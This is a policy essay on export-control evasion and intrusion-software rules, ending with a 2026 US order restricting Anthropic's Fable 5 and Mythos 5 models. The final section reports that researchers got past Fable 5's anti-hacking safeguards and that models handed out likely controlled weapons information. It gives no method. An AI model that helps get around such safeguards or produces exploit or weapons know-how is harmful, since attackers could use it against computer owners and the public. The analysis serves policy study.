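The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had led his country's uranium enrichment programme, relied on deception. It sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The International Atomic Energy Agency later reported that Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. To fill that order, the network needed manufacturers to make the parts.

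A Malaysian police report of February 2004 describes one of the suppliers, a Malaysian company called Scomi Precision Engineering. In 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai-based businessman who worked with Khan, approached Scomi about parts that he said were for the oil and gas industry. Scomi made 14 kinds of aluminium component, and a Swiss engineer from the network advised at the factory. The company sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003 American and European authorities had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy, and found centrifuge parts on board in boxes bearing Scomi's name.

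The company said that it had believed the oil and gas story, and the police accepted this. The story was reasonable because oil companies do buy precision metal parts. The network had also divided the work among suppliers. Workshops in Turkey, for instance, supplied motors and electrical equipment. No single supplier saw a whole centrifuge, so each had more difficulty guessing the purpose than it would have had with the full order. The destination also revealed little, because the invoices led to Dubai and not to Libya.

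A catch-all rule might have made the company ask more questions, but Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law until 2010. Even with such a law, the company would have been questioning the people who had invented the cover story. The authorities found the ship through intelligence work. We can't tell from one famous failure how often suppliers' questions succeed, because refused sales go unrecorded.

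### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted the export to Russia of a very wide range of electronics, including ordinary chips. The forbidden destination was public knowledge, so evaders focused on hiding the buyer.

Investigators identified the foreign parts in Russian weapons by taking apart captured ones. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by researchers at the British defence institute RUSI, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. At least 80 were types that the United States already controlled. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, counted about 2,800 foreign components identified by then.

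These counts show who made a part but rarely when Russia bought it or who sold it. A chip in a missile fired in 2022 may have sat in a Russian warehouse for years, and the count is higher partly because more weapons were dismantled. Trade data fill some of the gap because they record new imports, which stockpiles can't explain. The KSE Institute found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods important on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions.

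Trade data also indicate the routes. The New York Times reported in April 2023, citing a BIS document, that Armenia had imported 515% more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and 212% more from the European Union. Armenia then sent 97% of those products on to Russia. Trading companies in Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also served as intermediaries. To an American distributor, an order from such a company could look like an ordinary one from a country under no embargo. Together with the dismantled missiles, the customs figures make large-scale diversion hard to doubt, though they can't prove that a particular chip ended up in a weapon.

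The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan responded with the Common High Priority List. It covers 50 of the six-digit customs codes that traders worldwide use to declare goods, and ranks them in tiers by the goods' importance to Russian weapons. The top tier has four codes, all for integrated circuits. Anyone sending listed goods to a country from which they might be re-exported to Russia is expected to take extra care, and BIS recommends asking the customer for a written certification. EU law requires many exporters to prohibit re-export to Russia in their contracts.

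Using customs codes meant classifying by item again, much more crudely than the chip entry did. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers of every quality, so the controller in a washing machine has the same code as one in a cruise missile. A technical limit would have been useless because the missiles used ordinary parts. The codes already appear on shipping documents and in national trade statistics, so a customs officer or a bank can recognise one without understanding electronics, and officials can notice when a small country suddenly imports six times as many processors. The drawbacks are that many harmless orders now attract suspicion and a dishonest trader can still write a different code on the form.

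### New companies and the 50% rule

Governments can also publish the names of the intermediaries they discover, as the Entity List does, but a listed company can set up a subsidiary faster than officials can identify and list it. Before September 2025, BIS did not automatically apply a listing to a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity. An exporter was supposed to treat the connection as a red flag, but if the exporter resolved its doubts, the subsidiary could buy goods that its parent could not.

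The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, replaced this with an ownership test. A foreign company became subject to the same restrictions as its owners if listed parties together held 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. If two listed companies each held 30% of a joint venture, the restrictions would apply to it. They would not apply if its only listed owner held 49%, but the exporter would still have to treat that stake as a red flag. An exporter that knew of a listed owner also had to find out the size of the holding, and needed a licence if it could not.

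The rule's main advantage over a list of names was that it covered companies nobody in government had heard of. But it shifted the research to exporters, who would have to trace shareholders through countries with poor or secret company registers. An owner could also avoid the rule by selling down to 49% or holding the shares through a friend.

The rule had been in force for only about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. So the rule was suspended for diplomatic reasons before anyone could learn much about its effect, and exporters are again left to judge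 unlisted subsidiaries mainly by red flags. The headquarters tests for advanced chips are separate rules and still apply.

### Five ways around a control

The cases involve five methods, each with some counterpart in how people can use AI agents. Evaders often combine them. Khan's network, for example, split its orders, gave a false purpose and shipped through Dubai.

| Method | Example | What it defeats | Official response |
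|---|---|---|---|
| Change the item | Nvidia slows the A800's links | A technical limit on a list | Measure something costlier to give up, or name the product in a letter |
| Split the order | Different workshops make different centrifuge parts; a customer rents chips in several data centres | A supplier's suspicion, or a limit on quantity | Add up the chips on a board or the capacity of linked data centres |
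| Misstate the purpose | A buyer describes centrifuge parts as oil and gas parts | An end-use rule | Compare the goods with the stated use, and warn suppliers from intelligence |
| Interpose a buyer | A trading company in a third country resells chips to Russia; a listed company founds a subsidiary | An end-user rule | Watch customs codes, or apply an ownership test (suspended until January 2027) |
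| Buy the service instead of the good | A Chinese company rents chips abroad | A rule about shipping | Require a licence for chips that will serve such customers |

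## The control on intrusion software and its exemptions for defenders

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to list the software that people use to break into computers. Such software is much harder to define than chips or centrifuge parts, which have properties that an engineer can measure. The arrangement's member governments (41 at the time) agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and then write them into their own export laws, though the lists are not legally binding. Members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union.

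Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the control on intrusion software to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with commercial Western software. Campaigners pressed Britain and France to act, and both proposed additions to the Wassenaar control list. France wanted to cover equipment that monitors whole national networks. According to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, Britain's proposal covered what it called "offensive cyber tools". FinFisher, which made such tools, was boasting that its product could get past 40 antivirus systems.

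### What the 2013 wording covered

The British entry depends on a definition of "intrusion software". The software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of the computer. It must also either extract or change data, or alter "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

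Software that meets this definition is not itself on the list. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) explain in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* that the control first defines intrusion software and then controls items related to it. The 2013 list covered systems and programs specially built to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software. It also covered the technology, meaning the technical know-how, required to develop intrusion software.

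Suppose a police force buys spyware, which is the kind of sale the drafters had in mind. The seller supplies a program that hides on a suspect's phone and copies messages, plus a console that officers use to install the program and read what it collects. The hidden program is intrusion software. The console is on the control list because it delivers and communicates with that software, so the seller needs a licence.

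Hired testers use penetration-testing software to attack a client's network and find its weaknesses. The software generates exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), delivers them past the client's defences and stays in contact with those that get in. The 2013 wording fits this software and the police console equally well. The two products differ in whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack, but consent is not part of the definition.

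Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's router. She emails the company a working exploit as proof, along with an explanation of how it gets past the router's protections. The exploit is intrusion software, which the 2013 wording does not itself control, so she can send it freely. But the wording does control technology for developing intrusion software, and her explanation may count as that, even though it would help the company fix the flaw.

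### The American proposal and its critics

The European Union listed these items in 2015. In May of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed an American version that was stricter than it had to be. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed nearly all the usual exceptions. It expressly included penetration-testing products and described the controlled technology as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked for information about it.

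The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) predicted a "significant negative impact" on open security research. TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls* quotes the company's estimate that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because the rule could cover its emails, bug-tracking systems and instant messages about flaws. Google wanted a standing exception for anyone reporting a bug to the manufacturer. Symantec and FireEye, which sell security software, objected to the definition of intrusion software. Their products hook into other programs and change how they run, as spyware does, so the definition could cover them too.

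Some of the trouble came from the American proposal rather than the Wassenaar text. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, argued that the proposal went much further than Britain's rules, which did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks). Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) replied to critics that the controls did not restrict research into exploits or their sale. That was a fair reading of the entry for exploits themselves, but it did little for the researcher in Ohio, whose problem was the explanation. BIS published clarifications, but Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, thought they fixed neither the breadth nor the ambiguity.

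Bratus also raised a more basic objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. He grants the appeal of judging a technology by its intrinsic properties, which avoids the difficulty of judging intent, but argues that this approach fails for software. The three cases support him. A technical definition can separate a pressure gauge for enrichment plants from a cheap one because the plant needs unusual accuracy, but a burglar's exploit needs no feature that a tester's exploit lacks. The drafters seem to have noticed part of the problem, since their definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and tracking programs by name.

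BIS withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed, but at the December meeting the American delegation could not persuade the other members even to narrow the wording.

### The 2017 amendments

A year later the members agreed to three main changes. They replaced "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", so that the control would no longer cover software that merely exchanges data with intrusion software. They excluded programs that only install updates, provided that the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorizes the update and the result is not itself intrusion software or a tool for it. They also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

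The police spyware stayed on the list because its console commands and controls the program on the phone. Much penetration-testing software stayed on it for the same reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) acknowledge that a lot of it is specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software. The new wording may have removed some defensive tools from the list, but it could not distinguish penetration-testing products from those made for intruders.

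The exemption for vulnerability disclosure helped bug reports most. It covers reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" in order to fix it. The researcher in Ohio can now send the German company both her exploit and her explanation. If she sends the same explanation to a broker who buys exploits for resale, she is sending controlled technology, because the broker is not responsible for fixing the flaw. Sharing it with another researcher out of general interest is not exempt either, but the regulations do not cover material she publishes.

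Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change, and so did Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who had advised the American delegation. Hinck was more cautious, pointing out that the broad definition of intrusion software remained and could still cover legitimate tools with other purposes.

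### License Exception ACE

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) finally added the items to the US control list. It took effect in March 2022 after a delay and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets many exporters ship without applying for a licence. ACE covers the intrusion-software entries and the French entry on network surveillance. Some related products fall under older entries instead, including covert listening equipment, which needs a licence for every destination.

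The availability of ACE depends first on the country and the recipient. The regulations sort countries of concern into groups: D:1 for national security risks, D:2 for nuclear risks, D:3 for chemical and biological risks, D:4 for missile risks, D:5 for American arms embargoes, E:1 for supporters of terrorism, and E:2 for countries under a unilateral embargo. The table shows how the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, applies to an intrusion-software tool.

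| Recipient | Country in no D or E group | Country only in D:2, D:3 or D:4, such as Israel | Country in D:1 or D:5, such as China | Country in E:1 or E:2, such as Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | ACE available | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence |
| Bank, insurer, hospital or subsidiary of a US company | ACE available | ACE available | ACE available | Licence |
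| Other private recipient | ACE available | ACE available | ACE only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | Licence |

Under the narrow exceptions, national incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan can receive tools for dealing with attacks, and police there can receive digital evidence of an attack on a favoured recipient such as a bank.

"Government" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as airports and telephone companies in which a government holds 25% of the votes. It excludes banks and hospitals, even state-owned ones. So an American seller could send a penetration-testing tool to a state-owned bank in China without a licence, but might need one for a private Chinese retailer that only wanted better security.

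Even in the table's favourable cells, ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator. Authorization also separates the shop owner and her hired tester from the intruder in the vulnerability search. Read literally, the condition denies ACE to a seller of police spyware even when the customer is a friendly government, because police don't ask a suspect's permission before reading the suspect's phone and the condition doesn't mention warrants.

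Like the catch-all rules, the condition depends on what the exporter can find out. In a May 2022 rule, published on govinfo, BIS said that "reason to know" means the same as "knowledge" elsewhere in its regulations. When exporters asked for guidance on recognising unauthorized surveillance, BIS referred them to its general advice on red flags.

In the same rule, BIS added the condition to the separate exception for encryption items, where it applies to network penetration tools and similar items. Many penetration-testing products encrypt their traffic, so they fall under the encryption entries. Without this change, a seller could have avoided the condition by adding encryption to a product, much as Nvidia avoided the first chip limits by slowing a link.

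Another gap is that the regulations control goods, software and technology but not services, so hacking is outside them unless a controlled item goes abroad in the process. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a tester who runs penetration-testing software on a server in the United States exports nothing, even if the client's network is abroad. By that reasoning, an AI agent could attack a foreign network from an American data centre without anyone needing a licence under these entries, as long as it left no controlled tool on that network.

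### How a list entry came to depend on the user

*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) identifies three assumptions behind any export control system, namely that governments can define the items, know whom to keep them from, and can actually control them. Governments define the items in lists and use licensing to decide who may not receive them. A definition alone was not enough for intrusion software, so the negotiators, and then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved questions from the licensing stage into the list entry and its exception. BIS calls vulnerability disclosure and incident response "qualified exclusions" that depend on the end use and the end user. To decide whether they cover a training course, BIS asks one question about the item, which is what the trainer will hand over, and three about the end user and end use: who is being trained, why, and what they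 will do with what they receive.

The technical definition still has some value because it limits questions about user and purpose to a small group of products. The exemptions then distinguish between the buyers of those products. A company that sells accounting software, for example, doesn't have to consider either question. This is a more modest system than the drafters intended in 2013. The later rules distinguish between recipients fairly well for bug reports, where the recipient's role is usually easy to establish. Doing this is harder for a testing product, because the buyer can use it against a different network the day after delivery.

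### What the control achieved

The evidence on spyware sales is weak and not encouraging. Hinck reports that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the European Union listed intrusion software in 2015. Some of those sales may have predated the listing, and others may have been licensed, since an export control lets a government refuse a sale but doesn't require it to. BIS's rules include an estimate of how many shipments will need a licence, but no measure of abuse prevented. The American control also has limited reach over makers based elsewhere, and the Congressional Research Service warns more generally that controls may be ineffective where foreign suppliers offer the same technology.

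The case for the entry is that it gives governments legal power over exporters. The catch-all rules on weapons did not cover software for spying on journalists, so a government that disliked such a sale often had no licence application to refuse. Once the console is on a list, its maker must apply for a licence, describe the customer and wait, and shipping without a licence is an offence. Privacy International, which had campaigned for the controls, cautiously welcomed them as "a foundation to build from" but warned that the definition was too broad. This seems a sound defence of having an entry of some kind, though whether it protects anyone depends on governments being willing to refuse licences.

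The critics won most of what they wanted on the burden. The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015, though fatigue may explain part of the drop. The remaining complaints were mostly about having to investigate people. One company said that exporters would have to check whether a researcher abroad had government ties before talking to him, which would discourage cooperation. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check but kept the requirement, because otherwise a hostile government could obtain the tools through a contractor. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes ACE as so "highly fact-specific" that it would help only a narrow subset of exports.

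BIS expected the opposite, estimating that each year about 1,010 shipments under the new intrusion-software entries would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a licence application. It also expected 120 applications under existing entries, and put the paperwork cost of the whole rule at $2,520 a year. BIS assumed that each form would take half an hour at $30 an hour, and left out the time a company spends working out whether it needs the form. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better number. The shipment estimates are also uncertain, because BIS had no trade data for the new entries and derived the estimates from general technology exports.

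### How long a list takes to change

Wassenaar members revise their lists once a year. In the cycle that Hinck describes, governments had until March to submit proposals, working groups discussed them during the year, and the members decided in December. Changes require consensus, so any member can block one. Once the members agree on a change, each government has to amend its own law.

That last step usually takes the United States less than a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) about six months after the 2012 meeting, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) about five months after the 2014 meeting, and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) about nine months after the 2015 meeting. At that pace, a proposal submitted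 in March takes at least 14 months to become American law.

The intrusion-software entries took more than eight years, from December 2013 to March 2022, and more than four of those years came after the members had agreed on the repairs. Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 24, 2018* (2018) records the American rule that carried out the main 2017 changes within ten months, but BIS left the intrusion-software changes for another three years. Entries based on a numerical threshold are much easier to revise, because only the number has to change. At the same 2017 meeting, the members raised a limit on computer performance from 16 to 29 units, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists*. To repair the intrusion-software entries, the members had to renegotiate what they covered.

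Some countries adopt changes to the Wassenaar list without a separate national decision. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* gives the example of Israel, which is not a member but whose law refers to the list "as periodically updated". Israel therefore adopted the flawed 2013 wording automatically, and by early 2016 its officials were trying to write a more rigorous definition. A few months later they changed course and substantially reduced the licence requirements. The American delay spared researchers from the 2013 wording, but for eight years it also left the United States without a specific entry for the spyware consoles that had prompted the control.

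## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, worried about uses similar to those of intrusion software, put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control three days after their release. It lifted the control 18 days later, whereas Wassenaar's members took four years to fix their control on that software.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

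### From release to withdrawal

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not describe the threat.

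Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". An individual is a "foreign person" if they are neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered many people inside the United States, including some Anthropic staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users that evening.

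Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the named organisations were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

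On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

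### Two accounts of the trigger

The officials say that Anthropic refused to deal with a serious danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort after the company had declined to fix the problem or pull the model. Another official gave Axios a somewhat different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A better filter on Fable 5 would address Sacks's concern but not the other official's.

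Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the work in question as little more than reading code and fixing its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write such code.

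Anthropic sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who had helped to renegotiate the Wassenaar control. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the work routine defence and says that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. Her assessment may be less independent because Anthropic chose her, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and was risking her professional reputation.

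Anthropic's account has more public evidence behind it, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Neither the Amazon report nor the government's assessment is public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to explain why the government acted so urgently on 12 June.

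Another trigger may have been officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to one unnamed person cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the controls. Some people also suspected a grudge, since Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the legal fight.

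### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence bodies in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

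The second ground fits the suspected Chinese access better than it fits the Amazon report, which concerned what the model would do for anyone. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

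On the first ground, four members of Congress from both parties asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that the order had no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be right for letters under § 744.22, but it leaves open whether Commerce could also use the Act's power over emerging technology without following the process.

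### A transaction rule applied to a whole model

Like the letters to Nvidia that HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) cites, the Anthropic letter went to one company about particular products, but its coverage of users was unusual. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to a customer in Canada, while Anthropic could not let a Canadian use Fable 5 even to correct a spelling mistake. The government had used a power meant for a particular end use to impose an item-based control on the model, combined with an end-user test based on nationality.

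A user's nationality is a poor guide to whether they are authorized to work on a piece of code. Suppose the shop owner in the vulnerability search is a Canadian living in Ohio on a work visa and the intruder is an American. The order would have barred the owner from using Fable 5 on her own code, but not the intruder from using it on the stolen copy. In practice, both would have lost access, as would the hired tester. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of other people did lose access.

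The 26 June list worked like the Entity List in reverse, naming those who could have the item. This probably suited defenders better than the nationality test, because it favoured organisations that run critical infrastructure and it let their foreign staff work. But small firms and independent testers were unlikely to be on it. Since 30 June, whether Anthropic needs a licence has depended largely on its own conduct, including how well it watches for misuse.

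The government never published a technical threshold. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. An AI developer can't look up that level the way a maker of pressure transducers can check its product against the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical parameters and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list.

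BIS had tried a numerical entry in January 2025, when it listed the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The threshold was easy to state, but it measured the computation used in training, not what the model could do. It would also have put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same class, because the difference between them is in their safeguards. An entry that separated them would have to describe both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic changed the safeguards within three weeks.

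### Whether access is an export

Export law assumes that something moves from one jurisdiction to another. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that access to a capability crosses the border while possession of the technology does not. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous answers the model can give, and any access to the running model.

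The model weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might be needed to fix the safeguards.

Access to a model fits the definition of an export much less well. The regulations treat a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, which agrees with its older opinions on cloud computing.

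The House seemed to share that view. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers let someone copy much of a model's ability, access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.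 Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it seems a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a Canadian from asking a single question.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the legal question. The November rule on rented chips avoided that question by controlling the hardware instead.

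### Whether an answer can be controlled technology

The case for controlling a model's answers is stronger. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. A missile schematic from a model is as useful to a foreign army as one from a leaked file. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's outputs can clearly meet this definition, or the similar one in the State Department's rules on arms.

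The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the arms export rules to test whether AI models would give out controlled information. It asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. Nobody built the weapons to check the answers, so the test shows that models can give such answers but not how useful they are.

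Just Security argues that the exporter would be the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access and with what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information covers much of what a model repeats from the internet. But a model may combine public facts into something nobody has published, and sending a reply to one user does not publish it.

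In the vulnerability search, this approach would treat the agent's explanation of an exploit as the item to classify. Like the Ohio researcher's explanation, it might count as controlled technology, but the exemption for vulnerability disclosure could apply to it too. The order on the whole model had no such exemption.

This theory is hard to apply in practice because an expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and an agent would need that decision for every reply. The answer can also depend on the reader's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Nor can the theory easily justify the June order, because Lutnick named the models in his letter but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

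### Added risk or capability

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could use to decide which models to control. A model meets the added-risk test if it materially expands what an adversary can already do with other tools. This added ability is often called uplift. A model meets the capability test if it has a sensitive ability, even if other tools already provide it. The table applies both tests, taking the sensitive ability to be finding software flaws and showing how to exploit them.

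| Case | Added-risk test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with few safeguards | Control it, if it is as far ahead as Anthropic says | Control it |
| Fable 5, as the Amazon researchers used it | Leave it alone, if weaker models can do the same work | Control it |
| A weaker public model that finds the same flaws | Leave it alone | Control it |

The best argument for the added-risk test is that controlling a widely available ability hurts the people who obey the control and hardly anyone else. Moussouris says that attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models while defenders lost Fable 5. Export law already includes a version of this reasoning, since BIS can relax a control when foreign suppliers offer comparable goods.

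To apply the test, officials need to know what adversaries can currently get, including foreign models and those whose weights anyone can download. They then have to compare the models on the same tasks, and the result depends heavily on which tasks they choose. Anthropic's comparison used the flaws in the Amazon report, which even a small model could exploit, so it shows that those particular results added little. To learn how much further the same bypass might have gone, someone would have to try it on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes don't establish that. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so the underlying model could fail an added-risk test even if the Amazon findings were trivial.

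The capability test is faster. By the time officials can prove that a model adds something new, its abilities may have spread irreversibly. Officials can also test one model without surveying all the others, and CAISI already runs such evaluations before release. They need to define the sensitive ability and set a level at which it counts. Hoefer warns that without such a level, nearly every frontier model would qualify. He also expects agencies to come to favour this test because it is easier to administer.

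The argument from irreversibility is strongest for published weights, which a developer can't take back. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did for every user within hours. Some harm would remain, such as exploits already delivered or a rival model already trained on the answers. But the ability to stop later gives officials more time to find out whether a hosted model adds anything.

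Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how much more a user can do with the bypass than with existing tools, which is the added-risk test applied to a bypass instead of a model. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could obtain it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

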